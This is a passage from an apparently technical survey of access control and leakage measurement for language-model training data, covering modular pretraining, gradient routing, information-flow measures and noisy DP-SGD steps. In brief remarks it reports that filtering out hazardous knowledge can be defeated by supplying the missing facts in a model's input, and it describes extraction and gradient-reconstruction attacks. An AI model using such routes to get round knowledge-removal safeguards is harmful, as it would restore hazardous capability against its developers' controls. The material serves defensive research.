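In Tiwari and colleagues' design, one company holds all the data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to owners who won't share theirs. Each owner receives a frozen public model, trains a new module alongside it on private data, and returns only the module. A router selects the modules useful for each token, using a vector that each owner trains for their module. The developer assembles the router by stacking these vectors, so nobody needs to train on all the data together.

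Shi and colleagues started from a public model with 7 billion weights and added seven modules, for subjects including news, code and mathematics. Most of the datasets were public and stood in for closed ones. The average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of about 24%, although the paper's abstract gives 41%. Deleting the news module made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks.

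Deleting a module and its router vector should remove the owner's data completely, because the other owners trained without it. An optional step to improve the router breaks this guarantee. Each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble its private ones, and the developer then adjusts all the router vectors together on those documents. The choice of documents depends on the private data, so some of that data's influence stays in the other owners' vectors after the module is deleted. Skipping this step keeps removal exact and lowers the average score only slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3.

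Keeping data in a separate module protects it only while that module is switched off. Shi and colleagues gave their models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the original. The combined model reproduced 0.7% of the documents when it included the mathematics module, compared with 1.6% for a conventional model trained on the same mathematics data. Anyone who has the module's weights can run it, whatever the access policy, so Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training for owners of sensitive data.

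### Routing gradients

All these designs need a label on every piece of protected data. Gradient routing can work with some labels missing, but it doesn't provide the exact guarantee. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) train one network on all the data and choose which weights each example may update. For example, text about viruses might update only a reserved group of weights, which the developer deletes after training. This restriction applies only to updates, and the model still uses all its weights to make predictions.

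Protected data can therefore still influence the weights that remain. For example, the weight in the one-weight model with loss ½(w − x)² and learning rate 0.1 can be split into a shared part u and a reserved part v, so that w = u + v, with both starting at 0. A protected example x = 4 updates only v, which becomes 0.4. A public example x = 1 then gives a gradient of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so u becomes 0.06. If the protected example had been 2, v would have been 0.2 and u would have become 0.08. Deleting v afterwards doesn't remove this difference in u. Switching v off during the public step would prevent it, because u would then be 0.1 in both runs.

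The same arithmetic shows why the method is useful. Because v already predicted part of the public example, u had less to learn from it. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned a subject, the shared weights learn less about it from unlabelled text.

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version in which text labelled as protected updates only the reserved weights, and the program switches those weights off for text labelled as public. If every example had a correct label, and shared parts such as the word embeddings learned only from public text, the shared weights would not depend on the protected text. But unlabelled text trains the whole network, which makes absorption possible and also lets protected text influence the shared weights. In an experiment on removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they left 90% of the non-biology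 text unlabelled.

They measured this leakage in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the protected subject. When about 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, were unlabelled, the model without its reserved weights was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is less than 1% of the unlabelled text, all of which a filter would have let through. The fraction fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. These models are small, and the figure is an average over test text, so it doesn't limit what any one document contributes.

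The newest successor is GRAM, which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) present in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. It adds separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language, and a developer can switch on any combination. GRAM deliberately lets some influence through. In the main experiments, text from a restricted subject also updated the shared weights with a probability of 0.3 or 0.5, which improves performance when that subject's module is on.

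Roland and colleagues also tested an exact alternative to GRAM, in which they trained the shared model without restricted data, froze it and added a small adapter for each subject. With complete labels, the adapters did about as well as GRAM in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM did better when several modules were active at once, and when half the labels were missing. With half the labels missing and the restricted modules off, GRAM predicted restricted text as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while filtering and adapters matched one 85% of the way through. A developer with reliable labels therefore has little reason to accept GRAM's residual influence, but one with poor labels may leave less unwanted knowledge in the model by giving up the exact guarantee.

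### Protecting a file and protecting a fact

Even when every file is labeled correctly, the same fact may appear in several files. Suppose a protected payroll file records that Ana earns 50,000, and a message in an open forum mentions the same figure. Changing only the payroll file leaves every answer the same, so the system satisfies noninterference. Any user can still learn Ana's salary, because the model learned it from the message. If Ana earned 60,000, both files would probably be different, and the definition of noninterference does not cover two datasets that also differ in a file the user may read.

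A narrower but useful guarantee remains. The answers depend only on the public model and the files the user may read, so they reveal nothing about Ana that wasn't already in them. But they may make that information much easier to find. A simple question can bring up a forum message that nobody would have found among a million others.

Facts spread between files in many ways. People copy documents, and Wutschitz and colleagues note that deduplication tools miss some copies and leave other connections between users' data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases quoted in its English training documents. A model can also predict some text without a source. In the FlexOlmo extraction test, the public model reproduced 0.1% of the mathematics documents without having trained on the mathematics data, apparently because the openings of those documents left only one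 likely continuation. Traits can even pass between models through data filtered to remove any mention of them.

The shared base model is a larger gap. Every design with modules or retrieval starts from a model trained on public data and treats that data as harmless. If a web crawl picked up a leaked copy of a protected repository, every user gets a model trained on that copy, even with the repository's module switched off. To avoid this problem in their own experiment, Wutschitz and colleagues used only preprints posted after October 2021, because GPT-3 might have trained on earlier ones.

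A model can also receive a fact after training. Rathi and Radford report that the document filtering in *Deep Ignorance* failed when an attacker supplied the missing information in the model's input. A search tool could also supply it.

A developer can respond by filtering more widely. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues compared a filter that removed only biology articles with one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The wider filter reduced the model's knowledge of biology further, which suggests that the model had been learning some biology from articles in those related fields. It also removed more of the knowledge the researchers wanted to keep. Cloud and colleagues describe the same difficulty with biological weapons. A model may learn enough from general biology texts to help build such a weapon, but removing those texts too could leave the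 model useless for biology.

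## How leakage is measured

A model that learns from protected data and answers everyone cannot satisfy noninterference exactly, so we need to measure how much an observer learns from it. Researchers in quantitative information flow have proposed many such measures, and two of them can rank the same pair of programs in opposite orders.

### Channels and priors

A program takes a secret X and produces an observation Y. All the measures start from the program's channel, a table that gives the probability of each observation for each value of the secret. Each row belongs to one value of the secret and adds up to 1. The entry in row x and column y is C(y|x). If the program is deterministic, each row of its channel has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A program satisfies noninterference when all the rows of its channel are the same.

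Measuring leakage also requires a prior π, the observer's probabilities for the secret before seeing any output. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues explain in *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (2019) that a prior can describe how someone chose the secret, or what the observer knows about the population it came from. Their example is a young person's location on a Saturday night, which is likely to be a popular bar.

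A small channel will serve as an example throughout. The secret is one bit, and the program reports it truthfully with probability 3/4.

| Secret | Report is 0 | Report is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Suppose the observer starts out thinking the secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then sees a report of 1. The pair "secret 1, report 1" has probability 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/8, and "secret 0, report 1" has probability 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/8. The first is three times as likely, so the observer now believes with probability 3/4 that the secret is 1.

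### Guessing and uncertainty

Bayes vulnerability is the chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try. Before any observation, the best guess is the most probable value:

V(π) = max_x π(x)

After an observation, the observer picks the best guess for that output. Averaged over the outputs, the chance of being right is

V(π, C) = Σ_y max_x π(x) · C(y|x)

For the noisy bit, the chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try rises from 1/2 to 3/8 + 3/8 = 3/4 after seeing the output. Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the later chance to the earlier one, here log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits.

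Mutual information measures uncertainty instead. It uses Shannon entropy,

H(X) = −Σ_x π(x) · log₂ π(x)

which is roughly the average number of yes/no questions that someone needs to find the secret with the best strategy. Mutual information is the entropy before the observation minus the average entropy after it. The noisy bit has an entropy of 1 bit at the start and 0.81 bits after the report, so the mutual information is 0.19 bits. No other prior gives more for this channel, which makes 0.19 bits its Shannon capacity.

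The two answers differ by a factor of three because they suit different problems. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, points out that mutual information suits a channel that is used many times, as in Shannon's coding theorem. A sender needs more than five uses of this noisy channel to send each bit reliably. Someone trying to learn a secret often gets only one observation, and can benefit from a guess that has become more likely even if it is still uncertain.

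### Two programs that leak about the same on average

Mutual information was for years the standard measure of leakage. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides, reproduces two programs with which Geoffrey Smith challenged that standard in 2009. Let the secret H be a random 64-bit number, with all values equally likely. The first program is

```
if H mod 8 = 0 then L := H
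else L := 1
```

and the second copies the last nine bits of H into L.

For a deterministic program, mutual information equals the entropy of the output. The first program outputs 1 with probability 7/8, which contributes 0.169 bits. Each of the 2⁶¹ multiples of 8 appears with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, and together they contribute 1/8 · 64 = 8 bits. The total is 8.169 bits, so the second program, at 9 bits, looks slightly worse.

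Programs that leak a similar number of bits on average can give an observer very different chances of guessing a secret. Suppose one program reveals all 64 bits of a secret in one run out of eight, an average of about eight bits per run, and another reveals nine bits in every run. An observer of the second program still has 55 unknown bits, and guesses them correctly about once in 36 quadrillion tries. Min-entropy leakage reflects this difference, since it is about 61 bits for the first program and 9 for the second.

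Fano's inequality, a standard result, converts the remaining entropy into a lower limit on the chance that an observer guesses wrongly. The limit can be very weak. For a program that releases 5 bits of a random 32-bit number, the limit is about 81%, while the true chance is above 99.999999%. No inequality of this kind can be much better, because for Smith's first program the limit is already close to the true error rate of 7/8.

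Min-entropy leakage also misses some differences between programs. A third program outputs H with its last three bits set to 1. It too leaks 61 bits, because the observer again has a one-in-eight chance of guessing H correctly. But this observer always narrows H down to eight values and never learns it for certain. Which program is more dangerous depends on what the observer wants.

### Gain functions

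In 2012 Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Smith proposed putting the observer's aims into the measure. A gain function g(w, x) scores how much the observer profits from choosing guess w when the secret is x. The guesses don't have to be possible values of the secret. For a hospital record, they could be:

- a part of the record, with a gain of 1 for naming the right postcode and 0 otherwise
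- a property, with a gain of 1 for correctly saying whether the patient has diabetes
- a near value, such as an age, with a gain of 1 minus a hundredth for every year of error
- a set of three names, with a gain of 1 if the patient's name is among them.

The observer's expected gain before and after the observation follows the same pattern as Bayes vulnerability:

V_g(π) = max_w Σ_x π(x) · g(w, x)

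V_g(π, C) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x π(x) · C(y|x) · g(w, x)

The g-leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of an adversary's best expected gain after seeing the output to their best expected gain before seeing it. If guessing the exact secret earns a gain of 1 and any other guess earns 0, g-leakage reduces to min-entropy leakage.

Gain functions distinguish the two programs that leak 61 bits. If the observer may try eight guesses, they always find the secret with the third program, but only about one time in eight with the first. Now suppose the observer has one guess, gains 1 if it is right, loses 1 if it is wrong, and may decline to guess. With the first program, the observer guesses only when the secret is a multiple of 8 and gains 1/8 on average. With the third, every guess has a seven-in-eight chance of being wrong, so the observer declines and gains nothing.

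Alvim and colleagues proved in 2019 that every vulnerability measure that is continuous and convex in the prior can be defined by some gain function. If a measure averages over the possible outputs, convexity is equivalent to requiring that an observation never reduces the observer's expected gain.

### Bayes capacity

A developer who releases a model seldom knows who will study it, what they already believe or what they want. Bayes capacity removes the need to know. To compute it, take the largest entry in each column of the channel and add these up:

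K = Σ_y max_x C(y|x)

For the noisy bit, K = 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5. For a deterministic program, K is the number of different outputs it can produce, so a password check that only accepts or rejects has K = 2. The central theorem, which researchers call the miracle theorem, is that for every prior and every non-negative gain function,

V_g(π, C) ≤ K · V_g(π)

The proof is short. Let m_y be the largest entry in column y. In the formula for V_g(π, C), replace every C(y|x) with m_y. Because no gain is negative, this can only increase the sum. Then m_y no longer depends on x or w and moves to the front:

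V_g(π, C) ≤ Σ_y m_y · max_w Σ_x π(x) · g(w, x) = K · V_g(π)

An observer reaches this limit when the secret has n equally likely values and the observer tries to guess it exactly. The chance of success then rises from 1/n to K/n.

The observer who loses 1 for a wrong guess is an example of why gains must not be negative. Before seeing the output of Smith's first program, this observer does best to decline to guess, for an expected gain of 0. After seeing it, the expected gain is 1/8, and no finite factor turns 0 into 1/8. Adding 1 to every gain fixes the problem, because the expected gain then rises from 1 to 1.125.

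Bayes capacity can also reveal a leak that a single prior hides. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues) discusses a cancer test that is positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without it. If only one person in 125 has cancer, the best guess is "no cancer" whatever the result, because most positive results are false alarms. The min-entropy leakage is therefore zero. The column maxima, 0.90 and 0.93, sum to K = 1.83. An observer who values finding a case of cancer 124 times as much as correctly ruling one out gets the full factor of 1.83 from the test. Similarly, a model could make a rare fact about someone in its training set much more probable to an observer without changing the observer's best guess.

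### Maximal leakage and secrets outside the data

The information theorists Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) reached the same quantity from a different definition in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*. They let the observer try to guess any feature U of the secret, including features related to it only probabilistically, as a password is related to the rhythm of someone's typing. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the observation can multiply the chance of guessing U correctly, over every possible U. They prove that it equals the logarithm of K if the prior gives every value of the secret a nonzero probability. For the noisy bit, it is 0.58 bits, or 0.41 nats.

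The proof constructs a worst-case U by splitting likely values into pieces, and the observer must guess the piece. If one value has probability 0.6 and two others have 0.2 each, the proof splits the first into three, which gives five equally likely pieces. No guess is then better than another before the observer sees the channel's output, so only the output can improve the observer's chances. The limit stays the same if the observer chooses what to guess after seeing the output, takes several guesses, or only needs to come close.

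Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information, and it can exceed any fixed multiple of it. If the noisy bit is correct 51% of the time, K is 1.02 and maximal leakage is 0.029 bits, about a hundred times the mutual information of 0.00029 bits. Someone's chance of guessing correctly can therefore improve by a much larger proportion than a small mutual information suggests.

The secret U may also concern somebody who isn't in the data. Alvim and colleagues use an example from Cynthia Dwork, in which an observer knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. Publishing that average then reveals Turing's height, although no record of Turing went into it. The capacity still limits this leakage. If the published average is a whole number of centimetres and only 30 values are possible, publishing it can multiply anyone's chance of guessing Turing's height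 by at most 30. Mestel later derived an exact formula for this limit, in which the largest possible leakage about any correlated secret is again the logarithm of the sum of column maxima.

### Ratios and differences

All the gain-based leakages so far are multiplicative, meaning they are ratios of expected gains. Additive leakage is the difference between those gains, V_g(π, C) − V_g(π).

Alvim and colleagues show why the choice between multiplicative and additive leakage matters, using a system that stores random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals the password of one user picked at random. For an observer who wants the whole list, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. For an observer who wants the password to any single account, it rises from 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, to 1. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024, so the multiplicative leakage is 10 bits in both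 cases. The additive leakage, which is the difference between the two chances, is negligible for the first observer and 0.999 for the second.

Additive leakage, the difference between an attacker's chance of success before and after an observation, can also mislead. It is the same for a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 as for a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001, even though the second rise turns a hopeless attack into a practical one. Alvim and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that leakage matters only when both additive and multiplicative leakage are large.

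Bayes capacity also limits the difference. If p is the chance of a correct guess before the observation and q the chance after it, then p is at least q/K. The increase q − p is therefore at most q(1 − 1/K), and so at most 1 − 1/K. For the noisy bit, no observer's chance of a correct guess about anything can rise by more than a third. When K is large, the limit approaches 1 and is no help. The exact maximum increase is harder to find. Deciding whether the chance of an exact guess can rise by more than a given amount under some prior is NP-complete, so an efficient general method probably does not exist.

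### When one channel is safer for every observer

A developer may want to know only whether one way of releasing a model is safer than another. Comparing capacities isn't enough to settle that. Suppose the secret is which of three clinics supplied a record, with all three equally likely, and compare two channels:

| Clinic | A: first output | A: second output | B: first output | B: second output | B: third output |
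|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

B has a larger capacity than A, 1.5 against 1.42, and is more useful for naming the clinic. An observer who wants to know only whether it was clinic 3 can answer "no" before seeing any output and be right two times in three. B's output doesn't improve that chance, but A's raises it to 25/36, or 69%.

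McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2014) use these two channels in *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering* to show that A's min-entropy leakage can stay at or below B's for every prior even when A is not safer for every observer. They also prove that A never leaks more than B, for any prior and any gain function, if and only if someone could produce A's output by processing B's output without looking at the secret again. In terms of tables, this means A = B · R for some channel R.

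One direction is easy, because if A = B · R, an observer of B can apply R and then do whatever an observer of A would do. For the other direction, McIver and colleagues treat each table as a point in space. The tables obtainable by processing B form a closed convex set, meaning a solid shape without dents that includes its boundary. If A lies outside this shape, a flat surface separates A from it, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the scores of a gain function for which A leaks more than B.

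A second look at the data can help an observer without changing the capacity. As another example, suppose a channel reports the noisy bit twice, with fresh noise each time. An observer can ignore the second report, so two reports are at least as informative as one for every observer. The four column maxima are 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 9/16, which again add up to 1.5, so the capacity is the same. The chance of a correct guess also stays at 3/4, because two matching reports make the observer 90% sure and two conflicting reports leave even odds. But mutual information rises from 0.19 to 0.33 bits, and an observer who wins 1 for a right guess, loses 4 for a wrong one and may decline to guess gets nothing from one report and 0.31 on average from two.

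For a trained model, the theorem means that anything computed from the weights alone, such as a compressed or rounded copy or any number of answers to queries, can leak no more than the weights do. All of these measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, as McIver and colleagues note, so a real observer may extract much less.

### A single released model

The measures so far average over every output the program could have produced. A developer who publishes one model has produced only one output, which the average may describe badly. For example, if Smith's first program outputs a multiple of 8, it fully reveals the secret, however unlikely that output was.

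Measuring the leakage of a single output is awkward because subtracting the entropy after the output from the entropy before it can give a negative number. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) reviews a program that reveals only whether a secret is 00. The possible secrets are 00, 10 and 11, with probabilities 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. If the output rules out 00, the observer is left with two equally likely values, and the entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit. Subtraction then gives a leakage of −0.33 bits, even though the observer has learned that the secret is not 00.

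Soares and colleagues trace the problem to using the prior both to choose the observer's guess and to judge that guess. They instead judge the guesses made before and after the run by the best information available after it. By this measure the output helped, because an observer who kept the old guess of 00 would certainly be wrong, while one who used the output would be right half the time.

A bound on the average still limits how often a bad outcome can happen. Suppose K is 1,000 and an observer's chance of guessing some secret starts at one in a million. After the release, that chance averages at most one in a thousand. At most one run in 500 can then leave the observer with an even chance or better, since more such runs would push the average above one in a thousand. A developer can rely on this figure before training but can't use it to identify the unlucky runs.

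### Questions about training data

To apply any of these measures to training, someone must decide what the secret is. If the secret is the whole dataset, a useful model will have a large capacity because it has to depend on the data. A limit of 1,000 bits on the whole dataset does not protect an individual patient, since all 1,000 bits could concern that patient's record. If the secret is one record and the others are fixed, the capacity can be close to 1 even if the model learned a great deal from the records together.

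Mutual information is useful for describing the typical case, such as how much a model retains of an average record, but it can't reassure an individual patient. If records are 1,000 random bits long, an average leakage of one bit per record allows for one record in a thousand being memorised completely. Min-entropy leakage addresses the patient's concern about exact recovery, but only for a stated prior, and it can be zero even when an observer gains the kind of evidence that the cancer test provides. With a suitable gain function, g-leakage can cover inference of a diagnosis or an approximate age, if the developer has thought of that threat. Bayes capacity also covers threats nobody has thought of, but it often overstates the risk from any particular observer.

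Bayes capacity can also limit how much untrusted data affects a trained model, which is a matter of integrity. If each row of the channel is a version of the untrusted data and each column is a possible trained model, switching versions changes the probability of any set of models by at most K − 1. This is because adding up the larger of the two versions' entries in every column gives 1 plus the largest such change, and that total can't exceed K. For the noisy bit, changing the secret moves the probability of a report of 1 from 1/4 to 3/4, a change of exactly K − 1. The limit is useful only when K is below 2, and it applies equally to harmful and harmless changes in a model.

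Leakage is also linked to accuracy. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) shows that learning algorithms with bounded maximal leakage generalise, meaning that their performance on the training data is a good guide to their performance on new data from the same source. If that source is full of bad advice, a model that generalises may reliably give bad advice.

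These numbers are hard to get for a training run, because the table would need a row for every possible dataset and a column for every possible weight file. A developer also cannot estimate the capacity by training many times and observing the resulting weights, because the number of samples required grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, as Issa and colleagues prove. A usable limit has to come from a proof about how the program works. *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (2025) derives such limits for systems built from many linked random variables. For gradient descent, *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (Biswas, Dras and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayes capacity to the noise that private training adds to each gradient.

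## One noisy training step as a channel

The channel of a single training step has an exact formula if the step adds the right kind of noise, though nobody can write down the channel of a whole training run. The standard algorithm that adds such noise is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. One step works as follows.

1. Put each training example in the batch with probability q, independently of the others.
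2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to length c. A longer gradient shrinks to length c and keeps its direction, and a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and divide by the expected batch size B.
5. Add Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) with standard deviation σc/B to every entry of this average.
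6. Move the weights against the noisy average, by η times its size.

The noise multiplier σ is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the most that one example can contribute. We can set c = 1 without loss of generality because the noise scales with c.

In the model that outputs w·x, the example x = 2 had a gradient of −16 when y was 6 and −12 when y was 5, so the new weight revealed the difference. Clipping to length 1 turns both gradients into −1, so the two runs produce the same weight even before the program adds noise. If y were 1, the gradient would be 4, which clips to 1. Clipping doesn't hide that change, so the program relies on noise to hide it.

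### Separating the noise from the data

*Bayes' capacity as a measure for reconstruction attacks in federated learning* (Biswas, Dras and colleagues, 2024) treats such a step as two channels in a row. In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals, compute gradients on their own data and send them to a central server. The server follows the rules but studies what it receives. Once a client has picked its batch, computing, clipping and averaging the gradients is deterministic. These operations form the first channel, C, and adding noise is the second, D. The server sees the output of the combined channel C · D.

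A channel's Bayes capacity is the largest factor by which it can multiply any observer's expected gain, and it equals the sum of the column maxima in the channel's table. In the table for C · D, the row for each batch is the row of D for that batch's average gradient. Two batches with the same average gradient therefore have identical rows, and repeating a row doesn't change any column maximum. Biswas and colleagues conclude that C · D has the same capacity as D, so a developer can bound the leakage without analysing the network.

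The equality holds only if every gradient that D accepts comes from some batch. If some gradients never occur, their rows are missing from C · D, and the capacity of D is only an upper limit on the capacity of C · D, which matters a great deal for large models.

The 2024 paper also assumes the worst case, in which C is invertible and an observer who removed the noise could recover the batch exactly. In the example above, no observer can tell y = 6 from y = 5 from the gradient alone. The lemma still holds there, but what leaks is information about the gradient, which an observer may be unable to turn into the training example.

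### One weight

With one weight, the gradient g is a number between −1 and 1, and the observer sees y = g + noise. Because y can be any real number, an integral replaces the sum over columns:

K = ∫ max_g f(y − g) dy

Here f is the bell curve of the noise, with height 1/(σ√(2π)) at its centre. If y lies between −1 and 1, the gradient that makes it most probable is g = y, so the maximum is the full height. This flat stretch has width 2 and area 2/(σ√(2π)). If y is above 1, the best g is 1, and if y is below −1, the best g is −1. The two sides are the two halves of one bell curve, with a total area of 1. Therefore

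K = 1 + 2/(σ√(2π))

For σ = 1 this is 1.80, or 0.85 bits, and for σ = 4 it is 1.20, or 0.26 bits. At σ = 4, seeing the noisy gradient once multiplies anyone's chance of correctly guessing anything about the example by at most 1.20.

These figures apply to one example when the observer knows the rest of the batch and can subtract its gradients. If the whole batch is secret, the sum of the gradients can lie anywhere between −B and B while the noise stays the same, so K becomes 1 + 2B/(σ√(2π)). For 128 examples and σ = 1, K is about 103, or 6.7 bits. Biswas and colleagues treat the whole batch as the secret, but their formula for Gaussian noise adds noise of size σ to a vector of length 1. Their algorithm adds noise of only σ/B to the average, so the formula fits a single example's contribution.

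Random sampling helps the single example. With probability 1 − q it isn't in the batch, and the output doesn't depend on it. The column maxima then mix in the same proportions, and the capacity falls from K to

1 + q(K − 1)

With q = 1/1,000 and σ = 1, this is 1.0008.

### Many weights

A network with p weights has a gradient with p entries, and clipping confines it to a ball of radius 1 in p dimensions. Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2023), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage*, work out the same integral for this ball:

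K = V_p / (2πσ²)^(p/2) + (1/Γ(p/2)) · Σ_{i=0}^{p−1} (p−1 choose i) · Γ((i+1)/2) · (1/(σ√2))^(p−1−i)

V_p is the volume of the ball, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The first term comes from the flat top and the sum from the sloping sides. For p = 1 the formula reduces to the one above. Biswas and colleagues give a version in which the sum is twice as large. That can't be right, because the capacity under unlimited noise would then be 2 instead of 1, but the error adds at most one bit.

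In Issa and colleagues' formula, the capacity keeps growing with the number of weights p, because the last term of the sum is always 1 and the one before it is close to √p/σ. This contradicts their remark that the bound goes to zero as the number of weights grows.

A result from a different field gives the rate of growth. Mourtada (2023), in *Universal coding, intrinsic volumes, and metric complexity*, studies how much longer a compressed message must be if its code has to compete with the best of many Gaussian models. The answer is the logarithm of the same integral. By an inequality due to McMullen, it satisfies

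ln K ≤ (Gaussian width of the set of gradients) / σ

The Gaussian width is the average, over random vectors with independent standard Gaussian entries, of the vector's largest inner product with any allowed gradient. For the ball, this is the vector's average length, which is very nearly √p. For large p, the true value of ln K is only about 1/(4σ²) lower than √p/σ. This gives the following capacities for one example.

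| Weights | σ = 1 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 100 | 14 bits | 3.6 bits |
| 13,700 | 168 bits | 42 bits |
| 1 million | 1,442 bits | 361 bits |
| 7 billion | 121,000 bits | 30,200 bits |

A document of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16,000 bits to write out. A limit of 121,000 bits for a single training step of a 7-billion-weight language model therefore does not restrict what the step can reveal about such a document.

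That figure, however, is the capacity of the noise for every gradient in the ball, and 1,000-token documents can't produce all of them. There are only 2^16,000 such documents, a tiny number of points in 7 billion dimensions. For N possible gradients of length at most 1, the Gaussian width is at most √(2 ln N), a standard bound on the largest of N Gaussian variables. McMullen's inequality then gives

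ln K ≤ √(2 ln N) / σ

The limit does not depend on the number of weights. For all documents of 1,000 tokens and σ = 1, it is 149 nats, or 215 bits out of 16,000. The limit is also useful for short secrets, such as a random nine-digit number in a document that the observer otherwise knows. With N = 10⁹, one step can multiply the chance of guessing the number by at most 625, from one in a billion to less than one in a million. If the document enters the batch with probability 1/1,000, the factor is at most 1.6. Capacity is thus a real constraint on one step of a large model, provided that it is calculated from the number of possible records and not the number of weights. The constraint weakens over a run because the logarithms for successive steps can add up.

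The bound also depends on how the program clips the gradient. If it limits each entry to between −1 and 1 separately, every weight gets its own one-dimensional channel. The bound of Issa and colleagues is then p times 0.85 bits at σ = 1, or about 11,600 bits for 13,700 weights, compared with 168 for clipping the length of the whole gradient. They also prove that, for this kind of clipping, uniform noise gives the smallest bound among symmetric noises that have the same variance and are most likely near zero. For one weight and σ = 1, it lowers the Bayes capacity from 0.85 to 0.66 bits. But this noise can be useless by the standard of differential privacy. It never exceeds 1.73 in size here, so an output above 0.73 proves that the gradient entry wasn't −1, and no finite ε covers that unless δ is at least 0.58.

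### Typical error

Mutual information behaves differently as models grow. Issa and colleagues quote an earlier bound by Pensia, Jog and Loh, which for one step and c = 1 is

(p/2) · ln(1 + 1/(pσ²)) nats

As p grows, this approaches a limit of 1/(2σ²) nats. At σ = 1 the limit is 0.72 bits, which is effectively the value for both 7 billion and 7 trillion weights. A typical observer learns little because the noise is spread over all p directions while the gradient's length stays at 1. Capacity, in contrast, keeps growing with p because it also covers an observer whose chance of guessing correctly rises by an enormous factor but remains negligible.

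Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, use mutual information to set a lower bound on the error of any reconstruction. If an observer receives γ bits about a record of m independent Gaussian numbers, the typical error is at least 2^(−γ/m) times the error of someone who ignores the model and guesses the average record. With 256 numbers and 0.72 bits, the ratio is 0.998. Real pictures are far more predictable than random numbers, so the method first estimates their uncertainty from sample pictures. Bourne and Allison obtain non-trivial bounds on four image datasets, even at values of ε above 10, which practitioners regard as weak privacy. They assume an observer who sees every noisy update and knows every other record. The bound is an average over records, though, so an attacker may still recover a particular person's picture well. Capacity gives a tighter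 limit on exact guesses. For a list of a million equally likely candidates and σ = 1, it limits the chance of picking the right one to 0.02%, while Fano's inequality with 0.72 bits gives a limit of only 8.6%.

### Reconstructing images from noisy gradients

Biswas and colleagues tested whether capacity predicts how well a real attack does by comparing Gaussian noise with von Mises-Fisher noise, which changes only a gradient's direction. With von Mises-Fisher noise, the program scales the average gradient to length 1 and replaces it with a random unit vector y, whose probability density is proportional to e^(κ x·y), where x is the true direction. A larger κ keeps y closer to x. The density is highest at y = x for every x, so the capacity K is that peak density times the surface area of the sphere. When p is much larger than κ, ln K is close to κ − κ²/(2p).

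The small network had 13,700 weights and was trained for three epochs in batches of 128. It classified 16×16-pixel images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The Inverting Gradients attack starts from invented images and adjusts them up to 10,000 times so that their gradient points in the same direction as the observed gradient. The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructions for two settings in which both kinds of noise have the same ε. A larger error means better protection.

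| Noise | MNIST, ε = 0.49 | MNIST, ε = 173 | Fashion, ε = 0.49 | Fashion, ε = 173 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.92 | 2.82 | 2.50 | 1.83 |
| von Mises-Fisher | 4.40 | 4.31 | 2.95 | 2.88 |

Raising ε from 0.49 to 173 made the Gaussian noise much weaker but hardly affected the directional noise. With clipping and no noise, the error on MNIST was 2.64 and the digits were easy to recognise, so the Gaussian noise at ε = 173 gave little protection. Comparing the two kinds of noise by ε would not have revealed this difference. Biswas and colleagues report that capacity was more useful for this comparison, since similar capacities went with similar errors for both kinds of noise.

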